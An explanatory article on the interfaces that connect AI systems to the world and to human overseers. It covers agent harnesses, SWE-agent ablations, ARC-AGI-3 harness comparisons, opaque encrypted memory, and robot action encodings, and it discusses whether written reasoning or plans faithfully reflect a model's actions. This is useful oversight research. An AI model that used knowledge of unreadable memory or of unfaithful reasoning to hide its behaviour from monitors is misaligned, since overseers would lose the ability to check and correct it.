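# Sensor and actuator interfaces for AI systems, and how their outputs are made readable to human overseers

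## What stands between an AI system, the world and its overseer

An AI system takes in information about some part of the world and produces answers, decisions or actions. Its core is usually a model, a neural network that has learned from data how to turn one set of numbers into another. The model has no direct contact with the world. Instruments and ordinary software prepare its input, other software and machinery turn its output into effects, and a further layer of software selects information for a person to review. Engineers call these connections interfaces.

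An AI system's reliability and human oversight of it both depend on the interfaces that connect it to the world and to its overseer. A good model behind a bad interface fails, and a person can correct only what the display reveals, and only with the buttons, prompts and settings available. The same arrangement recurs in coding agents, robots and driverless cars, in approval prompts and activity logs, in attempts to put a model's reasoning or its internal numbers into words, in machine-checked proofs and in European law.

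### The loop of observation and action

Researchers commonly describe an AI system as an agent that acts in a loop. In the textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, the agent consists of a controller and a body. The body's sensors convert stimuli (light, a keystroke, the contents of a web page) into percepts, the data that reach the controller. The controller sends commands to the body's actuators, which convert them into actions. The actions change the environment, and the loop starts again with new percepts.

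The chapter also gives the controller a compact mathematical form. At each time t the controller has a belief state sₜ, which is everything it has retained from earlier, and a current percept pₜ. Two functions then produce the command cₜ and the next belief state:

cₜ = command(sₜ, pₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ, pₜ)

The environment appears in neither line. If two different situations give the controller the same percept while it is in the same belief state, it will issue the same command in both, or choose with the same odds if it chooses partly at random. A better command function cannot distinguish the two situations, because its inputs are the same in both.

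There is a similar gap between the command an AI system issues and the action that results. In the chapter's example, a household agent orders 12 rolls of paper at $2.10, but the shop may have run out, or the price may change before the order arrives. Likewise, a robot told to travel east at 1 metre per second only roughly matches that speed and direction.

In most systems now called AI agents, a language model makes the decisions. It works on tokens, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as "integers that index into the model's vocabulary". Software splits text into words or parts of words and replaces each with its number, then turns the numbers the model produces back into text.

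The network computes many intermediate values between its input and output tokens. An activation is the list of these numbers at one layer for one piece of the input. Activations carry whatever the model has computed so far, but people cannot easily decode them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and manages the model's memory. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it also determines how to recover from failures and when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) states that a model without an interface to tools does not perceive or alter its environment.

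Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop of the company's coding agent, Codex, and the steps are much the same in other agents. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the response is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. The model itself only emits the text of the request and receives the result as text. The loop always ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but the main product is often the files that the agent changed along the way. A user who reads only the message has not seen those changes.

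### Four interfaces

The *sensing interface* is everything that turns the state of the world into input for the model, including sensors, the software that converts their readings, screenshots and the results that tools return. The *acting interface* is everything that turns the model's output into an effect, such as a parser (a program that extracts a command from the model's text), a software tool or a motor controller.

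A single component can belong to both the sensing and the acting interface. One example is a device driver, which is software that translates between a computer's operating system and a piece of hardware. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers access to the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver through which AI agents can operate equipment. Its "read" commands, such as "get temperature", belong to the sensing interface, and its "write" commands, such as "set temperature", belong to the acting interface. Anthropic writes that even with such a driver, its model learns about the physical world only through text and images.

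The other two interfaces connect the system to the *overseer*, the person who is meant to notice and correct its errors before, during or after it acts. The *oversight display* is whatever the overseer can see of the system's inputs, outputs or internal state. The *reply channel* is how the overseer answers, approves, corrects or stops the system.

This division follows how researchers define human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as monitoring and intervening, and say that intervening requires enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough control to do it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) had called these epistemic access and causal power in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Roughly, the display provides the first and the reply channel the second. But epistemic access also includes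 knowing which interventions exist and what each would do, so *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends including that information in the intervention interface itself. Sterz and colleagues also require two things of the overseer: self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, and the intention to reduce the risk.

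A good display does not necessarily show everything. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its detailed steps, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They add that if the system asks only after it has done something irreversible, the overseer is merely notified and no longer has any control.

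### A greenhouse with four faults

In a hypothetical greenhouse on a summer afternoon, the air is at 31 °C, the grower wants 24 °C, and the roof vent is closed. The sensing interface includes every stage that turns these conditions into a line of text. A sensor gives 10 millivolts per degree, so it outputs 0.31 volts. A converter divides the range from 0 to 5 volts into 1,024 steps and outputs the step number, 63. Each step covers about half a degree, so smaller temperature changes are lost in the conversion. Software converts 63 back to about 30.8 °C and rounds this to 31. The harness then writes: "Air temperature 31 °C, target 24 °C, vent 0% open."

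The model receives the line as tokens and produces another, "Open the vent to 60%." The acting interface begins with a parser, which extracts the 60. A motor controller then turns the vent to 54 degrees, 60% of its 90-degree range.

A screen in the grower's office shows one word, "Cooling", which the software behind the screen picks whenever the latest command opens the vent. Below it, a Stop button cuts the power to the motor, and a box lets the grower type a vent position.

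Suppose one thing goes wrong at a time. The sensor may have drifted and give 0.31 volts when the air is really at 38 °C. The software may convert 31 °C to 88 °F but leave the label as °C. Or the motor may be stuck.

| Fault | Air | Figure in the model's input | Command | Vent | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 °C | 31 °C | 60% | 60% | Cooling |
| Miscalibrated sensor | 38 °C | 31 °C | 60% | 60% | Cooling |
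| Wrong unit | 31 °C | 88 °C | 100% | 100% | Cooling |
| Stuck motor | 31 °C | 31 °C | 60% | 0% | Cooling |

The fourth fault is in the last column, where "Cooling" covers a vent at 60%, a vent at 100% and a vent that has not moved. The label is obviously vague, but nobody can tell from it which row of the table describes the greenhouse.

A fuller screen that showed the line of text sent to the model and the command that came out would help an overseer notice the wrong unit, because no greenhouse reaches 88 °C. It would not help with the drifting sensor, because 31 °C is an ordinary reading in summer. Zhu and Cai warn of the same problem in laboratories, where a sensor can give a plausible number after a calibration fault. Catching the drift takes a second thermometer with its own circuit. A second screen that draws on the first sensor would agree with the first screen even when the sensor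 was wrong. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI systems have produced, gives the general rule that agreement between tools with the same ground of trust is not evidence of fidelity.

With the stuck motor, the fuller screen might make matters worse, since it would display "60%", which is the commanded position of the vent, not its actual one. A position sensor on the vent would reveal the fault, and so would a look at the roof. A temperature chart might also reveal it, though more slowly. If the air is still at 31 °C half an hour after the command to open the vent, something is probably wrong.

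An overseer who notices a fault also needs a way to correct it. A grower who discovers the drifting sensor can type 100 into the box to open the vent fully, but if the motor is stuck, the new command goes to that same motor and the vent stays shut. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option"; their example is a stop button that does not work. The greenhouse's Stop button works, and it bypasses the model, but it can only hold the vent where it is. The grower with the stuck motor needs a hand crank. Without one, the grower is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of doing so, which Gaube and colleagues consider the most critical failure of oversight design.

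### Legible, faithful, checkable

The greenhouse example shows why "transparent" and "understandable" are too coarse as descriptions of a display. People often use them as praise, but they cover at least three different properties.

An output is *legible* if its intended reader can follow it easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" similarly, for the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making in terms accessible to the people who deploy, operate, use or are affected by the agent. It distinguishes legibility from auditability, which is about whether anyone can reconstruct what the agent did. A legible output can still be false. An output is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the system perceived, computed or did, and *checkable* if someone can test it against something other than the system's own reports.

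An output can be legible, true or testable without being the other two. If the display reads "Cooling" while the motor is stuck, and the grower is in an office a hundred kilometres away with no camera or second instrument, the word is legible but false, and the grower cannot test it.

A file of the converter's raw numbers (63, 63, 64, 63) is an example of an output that is only faithful. It records exactly what reached the controller, but few growers could make sense of it, and once the afternoon is over they have no other record of the air to compare it with.

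The last combination is fairly common in engineering. Suppose the controller reports the vent's position to a maintenance program as 3C, which is 60 in hexadecimal notation. The grower cannot read the code, and it is also wrong because the motor is stuck. But the program compares the code with the reading from the vent's position sensor and detects the error within a second.

Faithfulness is a relation to the system, not to the world. If the sensor has drifted and the screen reads "31 °C" when the air is at 38 °C, the screen is still faithful to what the system perceived. Sometimes a person must settle what the words mean before anyone can judge whether they are faithful. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* gives the example of the sentence "the largest value is 0.37", which may refer to an exact value or a rounded one. "Cooling" is also ambiguous. On a day when the air outside is at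 35 °C, it can be faithful if it means that the vent is opening, but it is false if it means that the temperature is falling, because the open vent lets in warmer air.

These properties can also conflict. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace the path from a language model's activations to the raw text of its reasoning, then to a summary of that text, and finally to the explanation a user reads. Each stage can lose information or distort it. A summary may drop the hedges and self-corrections that would have helped a reader judge how sure the model was, and the final explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for accuracy. In the greenhouse, the single word at the end of the chain is the easiest output to read, but it omits nearly everything about the vent and the air.

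## Coding agents: how the interface changes what a model can do

A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it read files, change them and run programs. They are convenient for studying interfaces because nearly everything that passes between the model and its environment is text. Researchers can change the interface while keeping the model the same, then count how many tasks the agent completes.

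### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the greenhouse grower asks a coding agent to repair the software that labels Fahrenheit figures as °C. The model emits a request in the form that its prompt describes, here JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```
{"tool": "shell", "command": "grep -rn 'fahrenheit' src/"}
```

The harness parses this text, confirms that it offers a tool named "shell", and extracts the command. (Some harnesses ask a person for permission at this point.)

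```
grep -rn 'fahrenheit' src/
```

A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer. This command searches every file in the folder "src" and prints each line that contains the word, with its file name and line number. It finds 212 lines, most of them in test data. The harness has a length limit, here an unusually strict one of four lines, so it keeps the first two and the last two:

```
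src/convert.py:14:def to_fahrenheit(celsius):
src/display.py:88:    label = "fahrenheit"
[208 lines omitted]
src/tests/data.csv:901:fahrenheit,88
src/tests/data.csv:902:fahrenheit,87
```

The harness appends this result to the prompt, and the model produces its next request. The faulty line, line 31 of src/sensor.py, is among the 208 lines that the harness cut, so the model received the same text it would have received if line 31 were a harmless comment. The model may still find the fault with a narrower search, but nothing in this result points to that line.

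The harness also needs a rule for requests it cannot parse. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, documents one in *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, for a harness that lets models play puzzle games. The model may reply in free text that contains the name of an action, or in JSON with exactly one action, such as `{"actions": [{"action_type": "ACTION6", "x": 32, "y": 32}]}`. If the JSON is invalid, the harness queries the model again rather than searching the broken text for an action name. Such a search might select a move that the model had only mentioned.

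### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" in *SWE-agent*. It covers both acting and sensing: the commands a model can use and the format of the computer's responses. They argued that language models are a new kind of software user. Programmers have editors suited to human eyes and hands, while most agents had to use a shell that was also designed for people. A model has to process every token of a long printout that a person could skim, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

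Yang and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task contains a real issue report and the project's code from before the fix. The agent succeeds if its changed code passes tests that the agent never sees.

SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench tasks using GPT-4 Turbo, without changing the model. In the non-interactive baseline, a search program fetches relevant files and the model writes a fix in one go. This baseline solved 1.31% of the tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and 3.79% with Claude 3 Opus, the best earlier result. The SWE-agent paper also compares SWE-agent with a plain-shell agent on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks.

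| System, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Solved, SWE-bench Lite | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive baseline | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell, with demonstration | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 18.00% | $1.67 |

In their introduction, Yang and colleagues report a 10.7-percentage-point advantage over the plain shell, but this compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell agent without one. When both have a demonstration, the gap is 7 points. When neither does, SWE-agent's score drops to 16.3% and the gap is about 9 points. These are still large gains, given that the model's weights did not change.

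### Why the design choices helped

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the interface at a time to find out which parts mattered. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Part | Setting | Solved | Tasks of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | All parts as designed | 18.0% | 54 |
| Search | One result at a time | 12.0% | 36 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | 47 |
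| File viewer | 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% | 38 |
| Editor | No syntax check | 15.0% | 45 |
| Editor | No edit command | 10.3% | 31 |
| History | All earlier observations in full | 15.0% | 45 |
| Demonstration | None | 16.3% | 49 |

SWE-agent has three separate search commands for finding files by name, text within a file, and text within a folder. The folder search lists only the matching files and the number of matches in each. If a search produces more than 50 results, the harness returns none of them and suggests a more specific query.

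The one-at-a-time alternative copied the search function of human editors, showing each match with a few lines of context and offering a "next" command. A programmer would look at a few matches and stop, but the model tended to call "next" until it had gone through all of them. This could use up its budget of $4 per task or fill its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model did worse with this tool than with no search tool.

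The file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines above and below them. Printing a whole file puts too much text in the context window, while showing only 30 lines probably hides too much of the code around a fault. The model moves through the file with the commands "scroll_down" and "goto". With ordinary shell commands, it would have to calculate new start and end lines and write out the whole command again for every move, and it could get any of those calculations wrong.

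The edit command uses the same line numbers. To replace lines 404 to 407, the model writes "edit 404:407" followed by the new text, and the viewer then shows the result. Shell tools such as sed can also change a file, but they print nothing when they succeed, so the model needs another command to see the change. Multi-line changes are also awkward in sed. Without the edit command, the model solved 23 fewer tasks, the largest drop in the table.

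After each edit, the harness runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it. If the edit introduced a syntax error or an undefined name, the harness undoes it and returns an error message. In one run, the model deleted the parameter "orientation_strategy" from a function that still used it, and the harness rejected the edit. The message contained the error, the code as it would have looked after the edit, and the original code. When Yang and colleagues left out the edited code, the model repeated the same faulty command more often, and when they left out the original code, it sometimes worked from a wrong version of the file.

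The check makes some intended changes harder. To remove that parameter, the model must first remove every use of it or make all the changes in one edit. But errors were common enough to justify the restriction. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after a single failure.

A linter can check whether code is well formed, but not whether it solves the problem. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, classify the 248 unsolved runs on SWE-bench Lite. It classified 52.0% as wrong or overly specific solutions and 23.4% as series of failed edits. Its labels matched theirs on 87% of a sample they had labelled by hand.

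The harness also shortens the history. It keeps the model's earlier thoughts and commands but reduces all but the last five observations to one line each. This saves space and removes old views of files that the model has since changed.

One percentage point in the table is three tasks. Over six runs the average score was fairly stable, though individual tasks often switched between solved and unsolved. The five-task difference between the agent with and without a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the demonstration matters, but the loss from removing the edit command is hard to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues built the interface around GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3 Opus, the agent solved 13.00% of SWE-bench Lite, so the interface works with a second model, though its design choices may not all be best for that model.

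### Back to a plain shell

The SWE-agent team has since built a much simpler agent, *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of Python and whose only tool is bash, a standard Linux shell. In the project's description, the developers ask: "What if SWE-agent was 100x smaller, and still worked nearly as well?" With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the agent scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed. Gulati (2025) points out in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that it needs no special format for tool calls, since the harness extracts the command from the text of the model's reply. SWE-bench now uses this agent to compare language models because it gives them all the same minimal environment.

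So current models no longer need a special viewer and editor to do well, though such tools might still help. The 18% and 74% results don't show whether they do, because they come from different models on different sets of tasks. A proper test would run one current model with and without the 2024 commands.

Unlike SWE-agent, *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats agent-computer interfaces as a transitional fix for software designed for people, and argues for redesigning the software itself for machine callers. The success of mini-swe-agent is some evidence against this view, at least in programming, because the shell is a human interface and models can use it. But the shell is text-based, so we can infer little from this about programs with windows and menus.

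The 74% figure itself deserves some suspicion. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Some tests accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never gives, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't mention.

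OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from certain tasks. A model that remembers which file to change, and how, needs less help with searching and viewing, so memorized answers could make a plain shell look more adequate than it would be on unfamiliar code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in eight months.

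### One model, two harnesses, two scores

A more recent comparison, from outside programming, uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and it receives the new state of the board as text after each move. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores on the same day for the same model playing the same games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

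The Standard harness is a minimal interface, identical for every company's models. The model carries information forward through the game by writing notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders cannot see. When the conversation gets long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces earlier material with a shorter version.

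ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that influences how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

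The two headline scores come from different rows. At every effort level, the adapter run scored higher and cost less, for instance $17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column may well be noise. The difference between the columns is far too large and consistent to be noise.

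The harness supplies much of the "remember" function in the textbook model of a controller, sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ, pₜ), and the two harnesses do this differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months earlier, explained why this difference might matter so much. In July, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

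Shortening the history helped in SWE-agent, which deleted old printouts and kept the model's thoughts. The July harness deleted the thoughts first, which may explain why its result seems to contradict SWE-agent's. An agent probably needs to keep its conclusions more than the observations it drew them from.

The Standard score supports comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on that harness, so the like-for-like improvement is to 62.7%. Many reports instead compare the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage made this comparison.

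The adapter score measures the model together with its developer's software. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its case for using the adapter is reasonable, because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, and the adapter's features are general and contain no hints about the games, unlike a harness built for one particular game. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

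ARC Prize is keeping the Standard harness because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. It now reports both scores with separate labels, and does not claim that either score shows Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

### Memory that people cannot read

The interfaces in SWE-agent were easy for a person to follow, because numbered lines and plain error messages suit a programmer almost as well as a model. But developers judge an interface by how many tasks the model completes, so their tuning does not guarantee that a person can follow it.

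The notes that Astra wrote on the Standard harness are already hard to read. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which ARC Prize interprets as an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". A patient reader can decode such notes using the replays that ARC Prize publishes, and can check them against the recorded moves.

With compaction, the overseer cannot read the stored memory. The harness receives an encrypted item and passes it back to the model with the next request. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Compaction*, describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Anyone who reads the agent's log later can see its moves or commands, but not everything it remembered when it chose them.

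The Standard harness and the adapter differ in both how much they preserve and who can read it, so the difference in their scores does not show that a good memory has to be unreadable. To measure the effect of legibility alone, someone would have to give the model its complete reasoning back in plain text and compare the result with the encrypted version.

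## Robots: from model output to movement

A coding agent's harness only has to pass text from the model to another program, but a robot needs motor commands many times a second, each a list of numbers. Many developers now generate these commands with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. They usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

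*RoboQuest* (2026) describes a typical connection between a VLA and a body, using Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. The sensing interface supplies three camera views, readings of the robot's posture, and the instruction. It shrinks each view to 224 by 224 pixels. If a camera sees an area one metre wide, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm, so thin objects can disappear.

Each action is a list of 12 numbers. Six give the change in the hand's position and orientation, one opens or closes the gripper, three set the speed of the mobile base, and two set the posture of the torso. Conventional control software then converts these numbers into signals for the motors. Developers have found several ways to get such numbers from a model that originally produced words.

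### Movement as bin numbers

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) treats movements as if they were words. An action has eight parts: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, one for the gripper, and one that ends the task. RT-2 divides the range of each part, except the end signal, into 256 equal bins and outputs the bin's number as a token. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) prints a sample action, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". It has seven numbers, but the text describes eight parts, so a reader can't be sure which number controls what.

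If one part covers a range of 10 cm, from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, each of the 256 bins is 100 mm ÷ 256 ≈ 0.39 mm wide. If the software converts a bin number to the middle of its bin, the rounding error is at most 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for picking up a can. With a range of one metre, the bins would be 3.9 mm wide, which might matter for inserting a plug.

During robot tasks, RT-2 can only choose valid action tokens, so the motor software never receives a stray word. Like the syntax check in SWE-agent, this ensures that the output is well formed but doesn't ensure that it is sensible. For example, RT-2 could still output "5 cm left" when there is a wall on the left.

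A bigger drawback is the length of the output. Fifty actions of eight numbers each take 400 tokens, which the model produces one at a time. In a smooth movement, most of these numbers barely change from one action to the next.

### Compressed tokens

*FAST* (2025) shortens the output by encoding a whole stretch of movement at once. It scales the numbers to a common range, then applies the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG images. The transform rewrites a curve as a sum of waves, and a smooth curve needs only a few slow ones.

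For example, four successive values for one part of the movement might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The transform turns them into about 1.00, −0.45, 0.00 and −0.03. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 10, −4, 0 and 0. Byte-pair encoding, which also produces the tokens of many language models, then replaces common runs of numbers with single tokens.

To move the robot, the software reverses these steps and obtains roughly 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76, which differ slightly from the original values because of the rounding. A larger multiplier would preserve more detail but compress less.

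Compression also makes the tokens harder to interpret. Someone with a table of ranges can decode an RT-2 action by hand, because each token describes one part of the movement at one moment. A FAST token can cover several waves, and each wave affects the entire curve, so no single token gives the hand's position at a particular time. According to *ActionPiece* (2026), several newer methods learn the whole conversion from data instead of starting with a fixed formula.

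### Continuous blocks from flow matching

*π0* (2024) outputs a block of 50 future actions rather than action tokens of this kind. It produces the block by *flow matching*, in which the model starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement.

During training, the software takes a recorded block of actions a and mixes it with random noise ε. The mixing level τ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the recording):

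x(τ) = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the recording, a − ε, given the mixture and the observation o. When the robot is running there is no recording, so the network's estimate v guides each step of size δ:

x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), τ, o)

If one number starts at −2 mm and the network estimates a direction of 10 mm at every step, ten steps of δ = 0.1 bring the number to 8 mm. *RoboQuest* uses ten steps for π0.5. In practice the estimate can change from step to step.

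Flow matching can represent several ways of doing a task. If some people in the recordings reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, the average of their movements runs into the cup. Flow matching can produce either route, depending on the initial noise, so the robot may move differently on two occasions even when the images and instruction are the same.

The block length determines how long the robot can move without new information. π0.6, a later model in the family, issues joint and gripper commands 50 times per second, according to *π\*0.6* (2025). At that rate, a block of 50 actions lasts one second. A robot that executes the whole block before using a new image spends that second acting on an old one, and a hand moving at 30 cm per second travels 30 cm in that time. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes the picture, the hand goes to where the cup used to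 be.

Developers can shorten this gap by executing only the first part of each block and then generating a new one, but this takes more computation. A correction typed into the reply channel can also be a second late if it takes effect only with the next block, so an emergency stop should act on the motors directly.

Newer systems combine these designs. π0.6 learns to predict FAST tokens during training, but a separate part of the network with 860 million parameters generates the movement by flow matching. *Rho* (September 2026) also uses flow matching. Each of its action lists holds up to 32 numbers, which may be joint angles or hand positions, absolute or relative. An overseer therefore can't interpret a value of 0.1 without the settings for that robot.

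### Numbers, lines and short phrases

With the *RoboQuest* settings, π0.5 outputs 240 numbers for each second of movement, as 20 actions of 12 numbers each. These numbers represent the command accurately. A program can compare them with the robot's position sensors or reject any that exceed a speed limit, but a person watching them scroll past would learn almost nothing.

A line drawn on the camera image is much easier to follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planning model that can mark points on an image to form a path that avoids collisions. An overseer could see at once that a path runs through a glass. However, a line on a flat image doesn't show speed or grip force, and it shows depth poorly. A line computed from the action block shows what the robot has been commanded to do, while a line from a separate planning model shows a proposal that the action model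 may not follow.

A model can also describe a movement in words before producing it. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) added a layer of short phrases to RT-2. Given an image and a task such as "close the pistachio jar", the model first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward", then predicts the action from the image, the task and the phrase. Software generated the training phrases from the robot's recorded movements. If the hand was mostly moving forward while the gripper began to close, the software wrote "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 different phrases without human labelling.

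Overseers can also use the phrases to correct the robot. They can see the current phrase, press a key to intervene, and type a different one or use a shortcut. The model then converts the new phrase into movement. For example, an overseer who sees the gripper closing too early can enter "move arm forward" without calculating any distances or angles.

Belkhale and colleagues tested this on eight difficult kitchen tasks with ten trials each. RT-H's average success rate was 15 percentage points higher than RT-2's 25%, and it was close to perfect with live corrections from a person. They also trained the models on 30 corrected runs per task. RT-H improved after training on typed corrections, while RT-2 fell to 13% after training on corrections made by remote control, which left RT-H about 50 points ahead. The 50-point gap is large, though the exact size of all these gaps is uncertain with only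 80 trials per model.

The phrases leave out a lot. "Move arm forward" gives no speed, and the model may also tilt the hand or steer towards an object. In tests on recorded data, giving the model the correct phrase reduced its average squared error from 24.9 to 17.9, so much of the movement still depended on other inputs. Belkhale and colleagues note that more detailed phrases would guide the movement better but would be harder to predict.

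### Plans written before moving

Newer systems write longer plans at several levels of detail. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a planning model breaks a request into steps and a vision-language-action model (VLA) carries them out. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner might check the weather forecast and tell the VLA to "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA can divide this into steps such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and then into small motions such as "move the gripper to the left". In one run, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the next line of text was about picking it up with the left hand.

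Google DeepMind claims that the text makes the robot more interpretable and lets people predict its next steps, but it supports this with examples rather than a measurement. Its results on long tasks show why a readable plan is not enough. The total failure rate was 22%. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 points, the VLA's failure to carry out a step for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for the remaining 4. A person reading the plan might have caught the wrong plans, but would have had to watch the robot to notice the failed movements.

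### Whether the movement matches the words

Even a clear instruction may not be enough to predict what a robot will do. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports real-world trials in which π0.5 was asked to pick up a Fanta from a group of drinks. It reached for the Fanta in nine of ten trials, grasping it in six of them, and picked up the Coke in the remaining trial.

A robot's written plan may not match its movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to write a plan before each stage of a task. On familiar tasks its plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movement. In one case the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese.

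To reduce such mismatches, the researchers had the model generate ten possible movements for each plan and simulated the results. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each predicted final image with the plan, and the robot executed the first movement that matched. In 50 trials per task, the robot succeeded 94–97% of the time on familiar tasks. When they changed the background and camera angle, success fell to 45%, still over 17 points above the next-best method. All the experiments were run in simulation, where the software could predict outcomes accurately. A real robot would need a good simulation of its surroundings to do the same.

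Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch between written intentions and movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short paragraph before every block of ten actions. They searched the paragraphs for an intention to grasp or release something, then checked whether the simulated gripper's fingers moved more than 2 mm during the next block. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they didn't move detectably.

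The 76.1% is less serious than it looks, because a robot may write "grasp the pot" several blocks before its hand reaches the pot, or while it is already holding it. Movements opposite to the stated intention are harder to explain. After a stated intention to release, the gripper closed further in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%. Some of these cases may be errors from the keyword search, which could match text about a later release, but the text is still a poor guide to what the gripper will do next.

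### Whether the words cause the movement

A model's written plan could match the robot's movement without influencing it, because the model might derive both from the same image. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving models, therefore distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. To find out whether the plan has any effect, researchers have to change it and see what the robot does.

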